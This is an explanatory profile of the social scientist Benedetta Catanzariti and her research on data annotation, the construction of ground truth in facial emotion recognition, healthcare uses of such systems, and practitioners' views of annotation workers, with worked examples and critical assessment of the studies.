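# Benedetta Catanzariti: career and research on data annotation, emotion recognition and healthcare AI

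## Career, collaborators and field of research

Benedetta Catanzariti is a social scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies how people classify and label the data behind AI systems, and how those labels come to be treated as objective. Her field is science and technology studies (STS), the social, historical and philosophical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. She has worked mostly on software that reads emotion from faces and, more recently, on AI for healthcare. As of August 2026, she is a British Academy Postdoctoral Fellow, according to her university staff page, *Dr Benedetta Catanzariti*.

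### Labels, annotators and ground truth

An STS researcher studies a laboratory or a software firm somewhat as an anthropologist studies a village, asking who decides what counts as a result, how disagreements end and what the instruments leave out. Asking these questions does not imply that the results are false. The Celsius scale, for example, is a human convention whose fixed points somebody had to choose and get everyone else to adopt, but it still measures temperature. Catanzariti asks the same kind of question about datasets.

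A developer who wants software that can spot bicycles has people label thousands of photographs "bicycle" or "no bicycle". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that takes in a photograph and returns the probability that a bicycle is present. A common training rule measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, then shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. If the model returns 0.3 for a photograph of a street with a bicycle, the error is about 1.2, compared with about 0.1 if it returns 0.9. After many rounds, the model usually does well on photographs outside the training set too. This is called supervised learning because the labels guide the training. The training procedure has access only to the images and labels, and not to the scenes photographed.

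Data annotation means attaching labels to data. It is one part of what researchers call data work, which also includes collecting and cleaning data. Annotators also check what models produce and stand in for the system when it fails, according to *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced annotation in India. The work has continued since large language models arrived. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) points out that annotation underlies much of post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how an already trained model behaves.

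Some photographs are hard to label. A bicycle may appear only on an advertising poster, or it may be a child's tricycle, or just a wheel may show from behind a van. Somebody has to write a rule for these cases, and it is seldom the annotator. *Reimagining Data Work* reports that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most categories and instructions, while firms usually send the labelling to low-income countries. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) drew on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies. They concluded that the interests and priorities of people higher up shaped the labels, and that almost everyone involved took this for granted. Earlier research had tended to blame biased labels on the annotators' own subjectivity. Two companies is a small sample, but one would expect one party to set the categories and another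 to apply them wherever a client pays for labels.

The finished labels become the ground truth, which developers treat as correct when they train or evaluate a model. If two of three annotators looking at the wheel behind the van answer "bicycle" and one answers "no bicycle", a majority vote enters "bicycle" in the dataset. A model that later answers "no bicycle" is marked wrong, and its score doesn't show that one of the three annotators agreed with it. There is a decent case for voting because it filters out slips and carelessness, but it filters out considered dissent too. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) goes further, arguing that annotation pipelines, by optimising for consensus and scale, erase the subjectivity they rely on. This matters little for bicycles, but careful people may disagree about whether the same face is "angry" or "in pain", and they can't settle it by going to look, as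 they could with a bicycle.

### Training and posts

Catanzariti came to these questions from philosophy, in which she took a master's degree at the University of Turin in 2016. In November 2017, the journal *Filosofia* published her article "Angelologia e burocrazia: tecnologie del potere amministrativo" ("Angelology and bureaucracy: technologies of administrative power"). Angelology is the theological study of angels. The article is her only listed publication from before her Edinburgh degrees.

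Catanzariti received a Master of Science by Research in Science and Technology Studies (STS) in 2019. In a note on a university course blog from 2018–19, she listed her interests as AI and intersectional theory, which examines how categories such as race, gender and class act together. She stayed on for a doctorate in Science, Technology and Innovation Studies. Her student profile at Edinburgh's Institute for the Study of Science, Technology and Innovation, *Benedetta Catanzariti*, places her work between STS and feminist studies and describes its subject as the practices, histories and epistemologies of computer vision. Another profile from those years, The New Real's *Benedetta Catanzariti*, describes her research on the design of facial and emotion recognition systems and on how people collect and curate the datasets of faces behind them.

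She received her PhD in 2023 for a thesis titled *Seeing affect: knowledge infrastructures in facial expression recognition systems*, about the classification practices behind emotion recognition for mental healthcare. The thesis won the Outstanding Dissertation Award of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science in 2023 and, in 2024, the Andrew Webster PhD Prize of AsSIST-UK, a British association of researchers who study science, technology and innovation.

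Before her present post, Catanzariti was a Teaching Fellow and a Policy Fellow, and for a time she held both posts at once. The University of Edinburgh's *Benedetta Catanzariti*, a profile from that period, lists both. As Teaching Fellow she co-ran Ethical Data Futures, a postgraduate course at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the university's centre for interdisciplinary teaching and research. Her policy fellowship was with the UK government's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under a programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). BRAID brings arts and humanities researchers into "responsible AI", the usual name for efforts to make AI development follow principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public research funder, pays for the programme, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme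 2024-25, Route B*. Catanzariti's policy fellowship produced a DCMS briefing paper on facial expression recognition in healthcare.

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, lists Catanzariti's project *Technology in Translation* in its *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2023*. The project began as a study of the organisations in which people develop AI, and she has since turned it towards healthcare. She had taken up the fellowship by January 2024. For 2025–26 she was also an affiliate of the Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities, an Edinburgh institute that hosts scholars for periods of research, according to its page *Dr Benedetta Catanzariti*.

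Catanzariti is also a Postdoctoral Affiliate of the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures, a part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute that studies the ethics of AI and other data-driven technologies. The Centre's stated mission is to "unify technical and moral knowledge" (Edinburgh Futures Institute, *Centre for Technomoral Futures*), and an initial gift from the investment firm Baillie Gifford supported its activities. The affiliation programme began in 2023 and had attracted about 50 researchers from all three of the university's colleges by the time of the Centre's *2023-2024 Year in Review*. Catanzariti has also been a core member of AI Ethics & Society, an Edinburgh-based network, since she was a doctoral student.

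### Collaborators

Catanzariti made her central arguments about emotion labels in her thesis and a 2025 article, "Taming Affect", both of which she wrote alone. Her work with collaborators covers a wider range of topics.

Catanzariti's most frequent co-author is Morgan Currie. In 2020 they wrote a magazine piece on drag, deepfakes and data politics. Currie then edited the collection in which Catanzariti published a guide to the ethical use of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and co-edited the 2022 book that includes Catanzariti's chapter on facial recognition and resistance to surveillance. In 2024 the two wrote *Chamberfakes* with Ben Collier. This 29-page report for the Scottish Centre for Crime and Justice Research covers the threat that generative AI poses to parliamentary democracy in Scotland. It differs somewhat from Catanzariti's other research because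 it deals with the output of models rather than the annotation of data that goes into them.

Catanzariti wrote "Everybody knows what a pothole is" (2025), a workshop-based study of how AI practitioners think about annotation work, with SJ Bennett and Fabio Tollon. Tollon is a philosopher of technology and a BRAID postdoctoral researcher, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Exploring Data Ethics at Easter Bush*. In 2021, Catanzariti and seven others wrote a short conference contribution on the labour behind AI, "The Global Labours of AI and Data Intensive Systems".

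Catanzariti's chapter with Lara Dal Molin and Vassilis Galanos, "Stay or Leave?", compares participatory and abolitionist approaches open to critics of data-driven systems. Participatory approaches broadly try to give affected people a say in how such systems work, while abolitionist ones would dismantle some systems or refuse to build them. In August 2026 the chapter was in press for De Gruyter's *Handbook of Critical Data Studies*. "Nuclear clouds" (2026), an article with L. Rella and A. Giacometti, examines how AI infrastructure and energy systems are converging. She also co-wrote the REALIGN Toolkit (2026), a guide to responsible research and innovation that has 15 authors, with G. De Togni as first author.

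### Teaching, and two essays about it

An earlier version of her University of Edinburgh staff page described Catanzariti as interested in engineering cultures "across industry, research, and educational contexts". She also taught Ethical Data Futures in 2023, Data Ethics in Health and Social Care in 2024, and Data and AI Ethics as Practice in 2025 and 2026. A student's post on the university's blog service, *A possible ethical future with AI* (2024), describes Ethical Data Futures as 12 weeks of group discussion in which students practised skills such as deliberation and contestation on real data practices. Catanzariti has trained doctoral students working on machine learning and biomedical AI in responsible research, and has supervised projects at a doctoral centre for natural language processing (AI that handles human language).

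Catanzariti published her first essay on teaching, *The politics of curriculum* (Catanzariti, 2024), in January 2024 on Backchannels, the blog of the Society for Social Studies of Science. In it, she looks back on 2020–21, when she joined the teaching team of an undergraduate computer science course at Edinburgh. Students worked in teams to build large systems that involved interaction between people and robots. She helped assess their demonstrations and pressed them to think about harm.

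Catanzariti argues that the structure of a curriculum teaches students to rank kinds of knowledge. She draws on the STS scholar Gary Lee Downey, who calls degree structures "curricular infrastructures". When technical subjects are core and social ones elective, students learn that technical knowledge matters more. She saw this ranking in two aspects of the course. Students had to design a complex system that solved a "practical and useful problem", but nobody discussed what made a problem useful. They chose complicated features, which often needed more data. A team might, for instance, use a camera for navigation where a less intrusive method would have worked. The course also rewarded projects that looked marketable, which Catanzariti thinks pushed students to put low cost ahead of quality of service, care and the environment.

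She doubts that adding an ethics module would fix this. She borrows the phrase "the myth of the ethical unicorn" from Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei to describe the belief that a computer scientist can gain ethical expertise by taking a few classes. She sees the obstacles as institutional. Industry and military grants often support computer science departments, and she thinks such funding does little to encourage teaching across disciplines. She would like courses to make room for students and practitioners who refuse to take part in harmful data practices, and for the role of organised workers.

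The essay is one teacher's reflection on one course. It has no comparison group and no record of what students believed before and after. The camera example shows convincingly how an assessment rule can turn into surveillance by default, though how often that happens elsewhere is unknown. Her claim that projects which truly improve users' lives "rarely prioritize cutting costs or saving time" is weaker. She offers no cases to support it, and there are obvious counterexamples, such as a cheaper hearing aid that can reach people who would otherwise have none.

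The second essay, "Bridging the Gap" (August 2024), approaches the same divide from the other side. Catanzariti wrote it with James Garforth, who organises the course it discusses, and Meenakshi Mani, a doctoral student in digital education who was the course's teaching assistant. The course, Translational Data and AI Ethics, is part of Edinburgh's MSc in Data and AI Ethics, which took its first students in September 2023. The term "translational" is borrowed from medical ethics, where it refers to moving from laboratory research to clinical practice. The University of Edinburgh's 2024/25 catalogue entry, *Translational Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethics (fusion on-site)*, opens with the question the course is meant to answer: "How should you talk to your technical colleagues about ethics?" For assessment, small groups design an intervention for a technical team, such as a change of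 process or a set of teaching materials. Each student then writes 1,000 words on how the design suits that audience and what it assumes about them.

According to the summary in the University of Edinburgh's *Translational Data And AI Ethics Postgraduate Course (Edinburgh Futures Institute)* (2024), the teaching moved from the people in the data and AI industry, to the settings in which they work, to examples of translational ethics. The students then worked with informatics undergraduates to develop start-up-style projects. Catanzariti had criticised the pull of marketable projects in an earlier essay, but the exercise fits what she there calls "critical participation", a term from Downey and others for joining technical work in order to question it. Catanzariti and her two co-authors drew on the students' response to discuss why such teaching matters in conventional computing and data science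 degrees, and how hard it would be to introduce there. Their own course is part of an ethics degree, whose students have already chosen the subject. The university listed 15 places for 2024/25 and still lists the course for 2026/27.

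## How emotion labels come to count as objective

Facial expression recognition (FER) software classifies facial movements and often infers an emotional or clinical state from them. It is part of affective computing, which tries to detect, classify or simulate human emotion and related states. Catanzariti wrote about emotion recognition in personal assistants in a 2020 book chapter, "Feeling Machines". Her 2022 chapter "Facial Recognition and the Right to Appear" covers facial recognition, a related technology that identifies people by their faces, and the infrastructural challenges of resisting surveillance. In her doctoral thesis, *Seeing affect*, she asked how the people who build FER systems come to treat their emotion labels as valid.

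### From a face to a label

Developers start with recordings of faces. Some ask volunteers to pose, some film people watching a funny or disgusting clip, and many download photographs from the web. They then need a way to label the expressions, and one option is to describe the facial movements first and assign an emotion later. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks expressions into 44 small visible movements, or action units. A coder looking at a smile might record raised cheeks and raised lip corners, and a separate dictionary translates the combination into "happiness".

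Coding film this way is slow. Alexander Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* (2026), a history of how emotion science and machine learning came together, cites Ekman's 1992 estimate that training a coder takes about 100 hours and coding each minute of film takes an hour.

Having annotators judge the emotion directly is cheaper. For the dataset in *Towards East Asian Facial Expression Recognition in the Real World*, the researchers recruited three members of their own lab and gave them one hour of training, which included some FACS. The three practised on 210 images, and an administrator reviewed the results with them to make sure they understood the categories. They then sorted faces into six basic emotions and "neutral", and discarded any that fitted none of the seven, such as sleepy or bored faces.

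Developers then train the network much as they would train one to recognise bicycles. A photograph 30 pixels high and 30 wide becomes 900 grey values, which the network turns into one score per category. A final step raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving seven probabilities that add up to 1. Developers test the trained network on labelled faces they kept out of training. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the network classifies any sleepy face it later receives as some mixture of the seven categories, even though the annotators had removed such faces from the training data.

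Other teams use different emotion categories. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, 3,293 online raters judged nearly 325,000 short video clips using 42 categories, including awe, nostalgia and pain. Only two people rated each clip because there were so many. A developer can't determine from a photograph whether seven categories or 42 is the right number. Whichever the developer picks, the labels then serve as the standard. In *Our labelling team*, an account of how it develops its emotion software, the company Smart Eye calls the human labels "the ground truth against which the algorithm is tested".

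### The dispute over faces

Ekman thought that the emotion categories already existed as a result of evolution. His basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions each have a characteristic expression, which people everywhere share. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reviews his best-known evidence, in which he asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, say, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised the Americans' poses. In a 1969 study, Ekman and his colleagues had people in several countries match photographs to a list of six emotion words. Agreement with the intended word was generally high in the United States, Brazil and Japan, and lower in Papua New Guinea.

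Critics of these experiments object to the posed faces and to the short list of permitted answers. The 1969 team had also searched 3,000 photographs for those showing "only the pure display of a single affect". A more basic problem is that such a test measures only how people respond to faces. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise researchers for conflating how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the feelings behind them, and how others respond to the look of a face whatever the person feels. If most people call a posed scowl "angry", we still don't know how often angry people scowl, or how often people scowl for other reasons.

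Evidence on how people produce expressions gives the theory less support. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors portraying emotions in a range of scenarios. For some emotions, the actors made the expected expression moderately often and it was moderately specific to that emotion, but the figures were well below what an observer would need to infer an emotion with confidence. Jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

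The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett developed the main rival to basic emotion theory, the theory of constructed emotion. On this view, people make a best guess about what someone feels from all the available clues, of which the face is only one. Newer versions of basic emotion theory also give context a role, as *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* explains, but they still treat prototypical expressions as signals of particular emotions. Many FER datasets consist of tightly cropped photographs, which leave out context that matters on either view.

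### What practitioners decide

Catanzariti starts from this controversy in *Seeing affect*. She observes that affective computing often relies on contested psychology, and that practitioners have mostly stayed out of the debate, concentrating on building something that works or on improving the state of the art. She calls this stance agnosticism.

Her thesis begins with a history of attempts to quantify emotional behaviour, from which she takes three themes into the rest of the work. First, appeals to science help turn affective behaviours into "objective" facts. Second, people have to interpret affective data before it means anything. Third, schemes for measuring emotion are prescriptive and performative, meaning that they set standards for emotion and help produce what they describe. An episode in Campolo's history illustrates the second theme. Before FACS, Ekman, Friesen and Silvan Tomkins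 built a scoring system that tied facial movements to six emotions. They relied largely on their own intuitions, which they tested "with a mirror and by looking at each other".

The main empirical evidence in Catanzariti's thesis comes from semi-structured interviews with affective computing practitioners in universities and industry, including the annotators who label the training data. She found them doing what STS scholars call boundary work, which means drawing a line around proper science and its practitioners to gain credibility. They also did a lot of local interpreting and standardising to make sense of affective data.

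Catanzariti uses the term "knowledge infrastructures" for the data practices, norms, routines, psychological theories and historical assumptions that shape what practitioners can see in a face. In the East Asian dataset, these would include the hour of training, the list of seven categories and the rule for discarding sleepy faces.

Catanzariti argues that practitioners decline to judge whether the psychology is sound, but still have to choose categories and settle ambiguous cases, because otherwise they would have nothing to train a model on. In her view, these choices are normative because they fix what will count as sadness or fear. If practitioners then treat the psychology as someone else's responsibility, it becomes hard to trace where the standard came from or to say who should answer for it. She concludes that policy and practice would benefit from closer study of the different kinds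 of knowledge, and ways of seeing, that go into automating affect.

The early steps are hard to dispute. Emotion labels depend on convention much more than temperature readings do, though an engineer might point out that every measurement involves conventions, including the Celsius scale, and that nobody trusts thermometers less because of it. If a mercury thermometer and an electrical one give different readings, a physicist can find out which is faulty, whereas an emotion label can usually be checked only against other people's opinions.

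The claim that agnosticism hides responsibility is weaker. A developer with no opinion about Ekman's theory could still publish the source of the categories, the annotators' instructions and a count of the discarded faces, so that anyone could see who had decided what. Responsibility is hidden when that record is missing, and agnosticism just makes it easier not to keep it. Catanzariti's wording allows for this, since she writes that agnosticism "can" hide responsibility.

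Some practitioners have addressed the problem directly. *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, by Hoque, el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, whom many credit with inventing affective computing, described how hard it is to get ground-truth labels for spontaneous video. *How emotion is made and measured* (Boehner, DePaula and colleagues, 2007) told designers that their methods depend crucially on what they take emotions to be. *Indeterminacy in Affective Computing* (Dudzik, Hrkalovic and colleagues, 2025) urged the field to consider meaning and context when collecting data. Catanzariti allows for such exceptions by saying only that practitioners are "largely" agnostic. Interviews are a poor way to learn how common this agnosticism is, though they are a good way to learn how it works.

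Catanzariti has continued this line of work since her doctorate. Her article "Taming Affect: On the Construction of Objectivity in Data Annotation Practices" appeared in *Digital Society* in May 2025. In a talk on how AI practitioners judge the validity of their models, she looked at FER systems for mental health. She argued that developers cannot compare a system's output with what a person actually feels, so they have to evaluate its performance and justify their work in other ways.

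### Agreement and truth

The most common substitute is agreement among annotators. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* describes it as a necessary step, without which the conclusions are questionable or even meaningless. Some researchers go further and remove data that lowers agreement. *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time* states that any human should be able to understand the expression in an image, and that images that fail this test are useless and should be removed. For *On reliability of annotations in contextual emotion imagery*, researchers had people relabel part of an existing dataset, then used a statistical filter to keep the most representative annotations for each image.

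Suppose ten annotators label a photograph of a nurse at the end of a night shift. She is in a good mood but very tired, so her eyelids droop and her mouth is slack. Choosing from the usual seven categories, eight annotators pick "sad" and two pick "neutral". The 80% agreement looks respectable, and it is about how often normal adults pick the intended emotion in perhaps the most standard set of expression photographs, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. The incorrect label "sad" therefore enters the dataset as ground truth.

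The annotators were fairly reliable, meaning that they gave consistent answers, but their answer was not valid, because it did not capture what it was supposed to. Adding more annotators would not help if they all make the same inference from drooping eyelids. A model that gives "sad" a probability of 0.9 for this face has a low error in training and is marked correct in testing, so the developer cannot notice the mistake from the score. Filtering out the two annotators who disagreed would raise agreement to 100% and remove the only hint that the label might be wrong.

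A developer could instead train a model on the share of votes each label received, as researchers did in *Computational Affective Science* (2026), a study of emotion in text. For the nurse, the shares would be 0.8 "sad" and 0.2 "neutral". This is an improvement because the model learns which cases people disagree on. But the shares still describe the annotators' judgments and don't show whether the nurse was sad.

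In practice, many FER datasets lack even agreement between annotators. In *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022) set aside the psychology and examined only whether observers agree. Only about a third of the widely used datasets they reviewed came with any figure for agreement. In one dataset of 450,000 faces, 92% of the images had a single annotator, and the two annotators of the remaining images agreed about 61% of the time.

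Cabitza and his colleagues then ran their own test, in which 198 students rated 30 unposed pictures of five people in an online class. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule, researchers should discard data that scores below 0.67 and rely fully only on data above 0.8. When the team compared which emotions each student had rated most intense, alpha was 0.32. Another group of students, who first watched the silent video the pictures came from, reached 0.34. In a follow-up, 51 students saw some pictures twice, and alpha for agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.41.

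The sample was small, with thirty pictures from one video, and the people labelling them were master's students at one Italian university, not trained coders. Scores for single emotions were also higher, up to 0.66 for anger among those who had seen the video. Still, if people can't reproduce their own answers, it is unclear what accuracy would mean for a model trained on them.

One remedy is to ask the person in the picture. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labelled the emotions in their own messages, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Some messages that their writers had marked as annoyed looked neutral to the annotators. The participants also occasionally reported that none of the available labels fitted, which the annotators never did. The study used written messages, not faces, and self-reports aren't a perfect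 standard either, because people can misreport their own feelings. But the result suggests that a list of emotions may seem more adequate to outsiders than to the people who have the emotions.

### Prediction without a theory

An engineer might reply that none of this matters if the system works. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Similarly, a model that predicts from video of a patient's face whether the patient will need treatment for depression within six months doesn't need a theory of emotion, or even the word "sad". Mistaking tiredness for sadness might help it, since people with depression often sleep badly.

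This is a good reply, but it succeeds only if the outcome comes from somewhere other than annotators' impressions of the same faces. Otherwise the argument is circular. The developers also have to test the model on new patients in the kind of clinic that will use it, and check that it works for different groups. A model that uses drooping eyelids to find depressed patients will also flag night-shift nurses and parents of newborns. And the model should add information to what the clinic already gets from, for example, a short questionnaire.

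High accuracy can also be misleading when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have depression, and the system is right about 80% of those with depression and 80% of those without. It correctly flags 80 patients and wrongly flags 180, so fewer than a third of the people it flags have the condition. That may be good enough for deciding whom to offer a conversation with a doctor, but it is far too unreliable for a diagnosis.

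The engineer also has to claim only that the system predicts later treatment, since that doesn't show that it detects sadness. Campolo's history helps explain why people move from the first claim to the second. He cites Catanzariti's thesis as an example of studying the computing side of emotion recognition instead of treating the technology as merely an application of psychology. She interviewed practitioners, while he uses published research to ask how machine learning changed the idea of emotion itself.

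One of Campolo's main cases is Marian Bartlett, who built early FER systems that learned patterns from the whole face instead of measuring features a person had picked in advance. In a foreword to her 2001 book, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that this kind of learning can extract the "underlying causes" of images. Campolo thinks this way of thinking has spread, so that when a model finds a pattern that goes with a label, people take its success as evidence that the label names something real beneath the surface. A foreword is weak evidence for the outlook of a whole field, but the inference is familiar, and the case of the nurse shows why it fails. *Interesting numbers*, an ethnographic study of facial coding in marketing, describes a similar effect. It attributes the method's popularity to the appearance of objectivity it gained when computers took over the quantifying from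 humans.

Catanzariti wants the origins of these systems to be visible so that someone can be held accountable for them. Campolo suggests that critics could also contest how designers and sellers evaluate the outputs, without first having to win the argument about psychology. His suggestion is probably easier to act on for a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system.

### Faces in healthcare

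During her policy fellowship, Catanzariti extended her work on the subject to healthcare. *Investigating the Impact of Facial Expression Recognition in Healthcare* covers tools designed to detect or assess depression, anxiety, autism, bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and to assess pain. Other critics had already pointed out the technical limits and privacy risks of such tools. Catanzariti examines their broader impact on society and recommends ways to identify and address harm.

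The uses on her list differ greatly in how anyone could check them. Most adults in pain can say so, and developers can compare a tool's output with those reports, but the patients who most need such a tool are often unable to speak. Autism is a lasting developmental condition, so correctly labelling a passing expression would not establish that someone is autistic.

The law also treats these uses unevenly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore doesn't cover a clinic that uses FER to assess its patients. Where emotion recognition remains legal, the Act lists it as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality and human oversight, among other things. The Act is not law in Britain, and Catanzariti wrote her report for the British government.

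The Act's preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its notion of emotion. A tool that scores pain from a patient's face would therefore fall outside the emotion recognition rules, although medical device rules may still apply. Similarly, software that labels the nurse in the photograph counts as emotion recognition under the Act if the label is "sad" but not if it is "tired".

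## How AI practitioners see annotation work

In *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) use potholes, which seem much easier to agree on than faces, to show how AI practitioners underestimate annotation. Catanzariti's interviews on emotion recognition dealt with the judgments that go into a label. Here she and her co-authors ask what the people who order labels think of the people who make them, and argue that this opinion shapes both the work and the data.

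### The workshops

Bennett and Catanzariti ran two 90-minute online workshops in 2021, with eight participants from universities and industry. They recruited internationally through social media, mailing lists and contacts at technology companies, and didn't pay participants. Four participants were AI researchers. The others were a project manager, a chief executive, a data lead at an annotation company and a researcher who also worked as a consultant. Bennett and Catanzariti call them "practitioners" rather than "experts" because who counts as an expert is part of what they are studying.

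The researchers used a shared whiteboard to show participants a diagram of a machine learning workflow, which they had based on earlier studies. Participants noted where their own projects differed from it, where they dealt with annotators and what they delegated. Small groups then discussed the comments. Bennett and Catanzariti analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers look for patterns in what people said and treat their own interpretation as part of the work.

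This is a reasonable way to learn how practitioners talk about annotation, but it can't show how many of them talk that way. The authors describe their findings as "illustrative, rather than representative" and attribute the sample's limits largely to the pandemic.

No one took part as an annotator. The participant closest to annotators was the data lead, whom the authors call Amie. She worked for an impact-sourcing company, an outsourcing firm that hires people from poor or vulnerable populations, and passed requests and complaints between annotators and engineers. The machine learning engineers Shawn and Antony were the furthest from annotators, having worked only with subject specialists or with anonymous people hired through a platform.

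### A pothole in Japan

Amie's example was a set of street images in which annotators had to identify potholes. It looked like a task she could send to anyone. After the annotators had started, her team realised that the images came from Japan, where streets and potholes looked very different from those in, say, Canada. The annotators struggled and began to consult each other, disagreeing over whether a shape was a pothole. Amie often had to settle such conflicts over seemingly mundane objects, although the engineers' instructions were usually "very prescriptive" and left no room for interpretation.

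Bennett and colleagues blame the assumption that everyday objects look the same everywhere. A further difficulty would arise even in Canada. Roads have cracks, patches and sunken manhole covers, and what counts as a pothole depends on what the client wants. A council planning repairs may want every shallow dip labelled, while a carmaker may care only about holes deep enough to damage a wheel. Annotators can't work this out from the photograph, so somebody has to tell them what the model is for.

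Amie found it hard to raise such problems with the engineers, who she said all laugh when they open a difficult image. The authors interpret this laughter as condescending. They may be right, but the engineers might also laugh because the image baffles them too.

### Cheap labels and expensive ones

Antony thought that annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk do careless work because of how they are paid. He guessed that they earn 20 or 25 cents per label. In his view, workers want to finish as many labels as possible, clients want good data, and engineers don't want to check it.

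Suppose an annotator earns 20 cents per label. If she takes 30 seconds per image, she earns $24 an hour. If an image of a strange-looking Japanese road takes her three minutes, her rate for that image falls to $4 an hour. Paying per label therefore penalises care on the images that need it, whatever the annotator's character.

Another participant, Aurora, recommended qualification tasks to "catch the good annotators". Bennett and colleagues object that this sorts workers into competent and incompetent without checking whether the task or the communication was at fault. A qualification test makes sense for screening out people who click at random, but one based on Canadian potholes would have tested annotators on the wrong kind of roads.

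Participants saw physicians who label medical images and lawyers who code documents differently from other annotators, describing them as "extremely high paid and sought after". Amie made a similar distinction, saying that an insurance company building a risk model would probably have its own underwriters label the data, whereas somebody mapping farmland could send the images to a hundred gig workers and ask them where the fields end.

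This remark is notable because it comes from the person who told the pothole story. The authors respond that agricultural images also require specialist knowledge. Amie could still be right about many field boundaries, since some annotation is simple and paying underwriters to do it would waste money. The workshops didn't measure how difficult any task was, so they can't show which low opinions of annotation were mistaken.

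Bennett and colleagues place the divide in a longer history. Drawing on the historian Lorraine Daston, they describe how early calculating machines needed operators to enter numbers, pull levers and check results. Employers gave this work to unmarried women, whom they could pay less than men. The work took constant attention, but people stopped regarding calculation as intelligent work once a machine was involved. Bennett and colleagues think annotators are in much the same position today, and that employers treat them as a computing resource with no expertise of its own.

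### Representation coils

The article introduces the "representation coil" to explain why the low opinion persists. The term adapts "data coils" from Beer's *The problem of researching a recursive society* (2022), which examines what happens when feedback loops build up in layers. For example, a music service recommends songs, people listen to them, and the company trains its next recommender on that listening. After several rounds, people's tastes are hard to separate from the effects of earlier recommendations.

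In a representation coil, an idea about a task or a worker circulates. People organise the work according to that idea, and the resulting work then makes the idea look correct. This also affects later tasks and roles.

Suppose an engineer assumes that everyone can recognise a pothole, so she writes a rigid instruction, hires the cheapest annotators and pays them by the image. Annotators who see unfamiliar roads have nobody to ask and lose money if they hesitate, so they guess. If their guesses agree, the task looks as easy as she thought, and if they disagree, the annotators look careless. Either way, she keeps her opinion and adds a stricter rule and an entrance test for the next dataset. She would have to hear the annotators argue about a particular road to learn that it was hard to read.

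The authors connect this to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a knower, for example by discounting what they know because of who they are. An engineer who ignores a warning about the Japanese images because "people on Mechanical Turk don't care" would be a clear example. The article's definition also mentions the tools available to the person, so a labelling form with no space for comments could contribute to the injustice even if no one involved is prejudiced.

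### Does the loop close?

The argument holds only if practitioners think annotation is simple and this belief affects pay and instructions. The resulting conditions must also keep annotators from building or showing expertise, and practitioners must take this as confirmation that the work is simple.

The workshops are the best evidence for the claim about beliefs. Amie said she made the assumption herself, Antony asked whether the discussion concerned "low-level implementation" or "high-level stakeholders", and the authors found the participants' accounts broadly consistent. Rohan, the project manager, had a higher opinion of annotation work. He described working with annotators as translation, and valued it because it showed him how far his thinking was from other people's.

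The link from belief to pay is weaker, because low wages have other causes. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, points to constrained labour markets, high youth unemployment and weak regulation in the countries where much data work takes place. A client could know that the work is difficult and still find people who will do it cheaply. Likewise, a physician charges a lot because other people also want her time. Pay also seems to follow the type of work only loosely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on the job board AITraining.jobs' own data, lists median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, they ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The category is broad and surely mixes different jobs, but beliefs about difficulty are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

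The instructions are also mixed evidence that engineers think potholes are obvious. That belief would explain why an engineer writes rigid rules, but not Amie's other complaint, that the rules changed every two weeks. She attributed the changes to engineers discovering new things as they trained and tested their models, so they had presumably noticed that the definition of a pothole isn't obvious.

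Those changes do support the claim about expertise, since they came when annotators had "just learned to master one specific way", and annotators often didn't know the reason for them. Evidence from workers themselves also supports the claim. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers inadequate training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that workers who fear losing payment suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants. But Amie's annotators did learn from each other about Japanese roads. They lacked a reliable way to get that knowledge to the engineers.

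The claim that the belief confirms itself has the least evidence. The researchers did not follow any team over time, and their evidence for different parts of the loop comes from different workplaces. Amie described the potholes and the changing rules at her company, while Antony and Aurora were talking about Mechanical Turk. In the pothole case, the loop broke, at least for Amie's team, because it "quickly realized" the mistake. It is unknown whether the engineers changed their minds. A better test would follow several teams through a series of datasets, give some of them regular reports from annotators, and compare how their instructions, budgets and opinions of annotators change.

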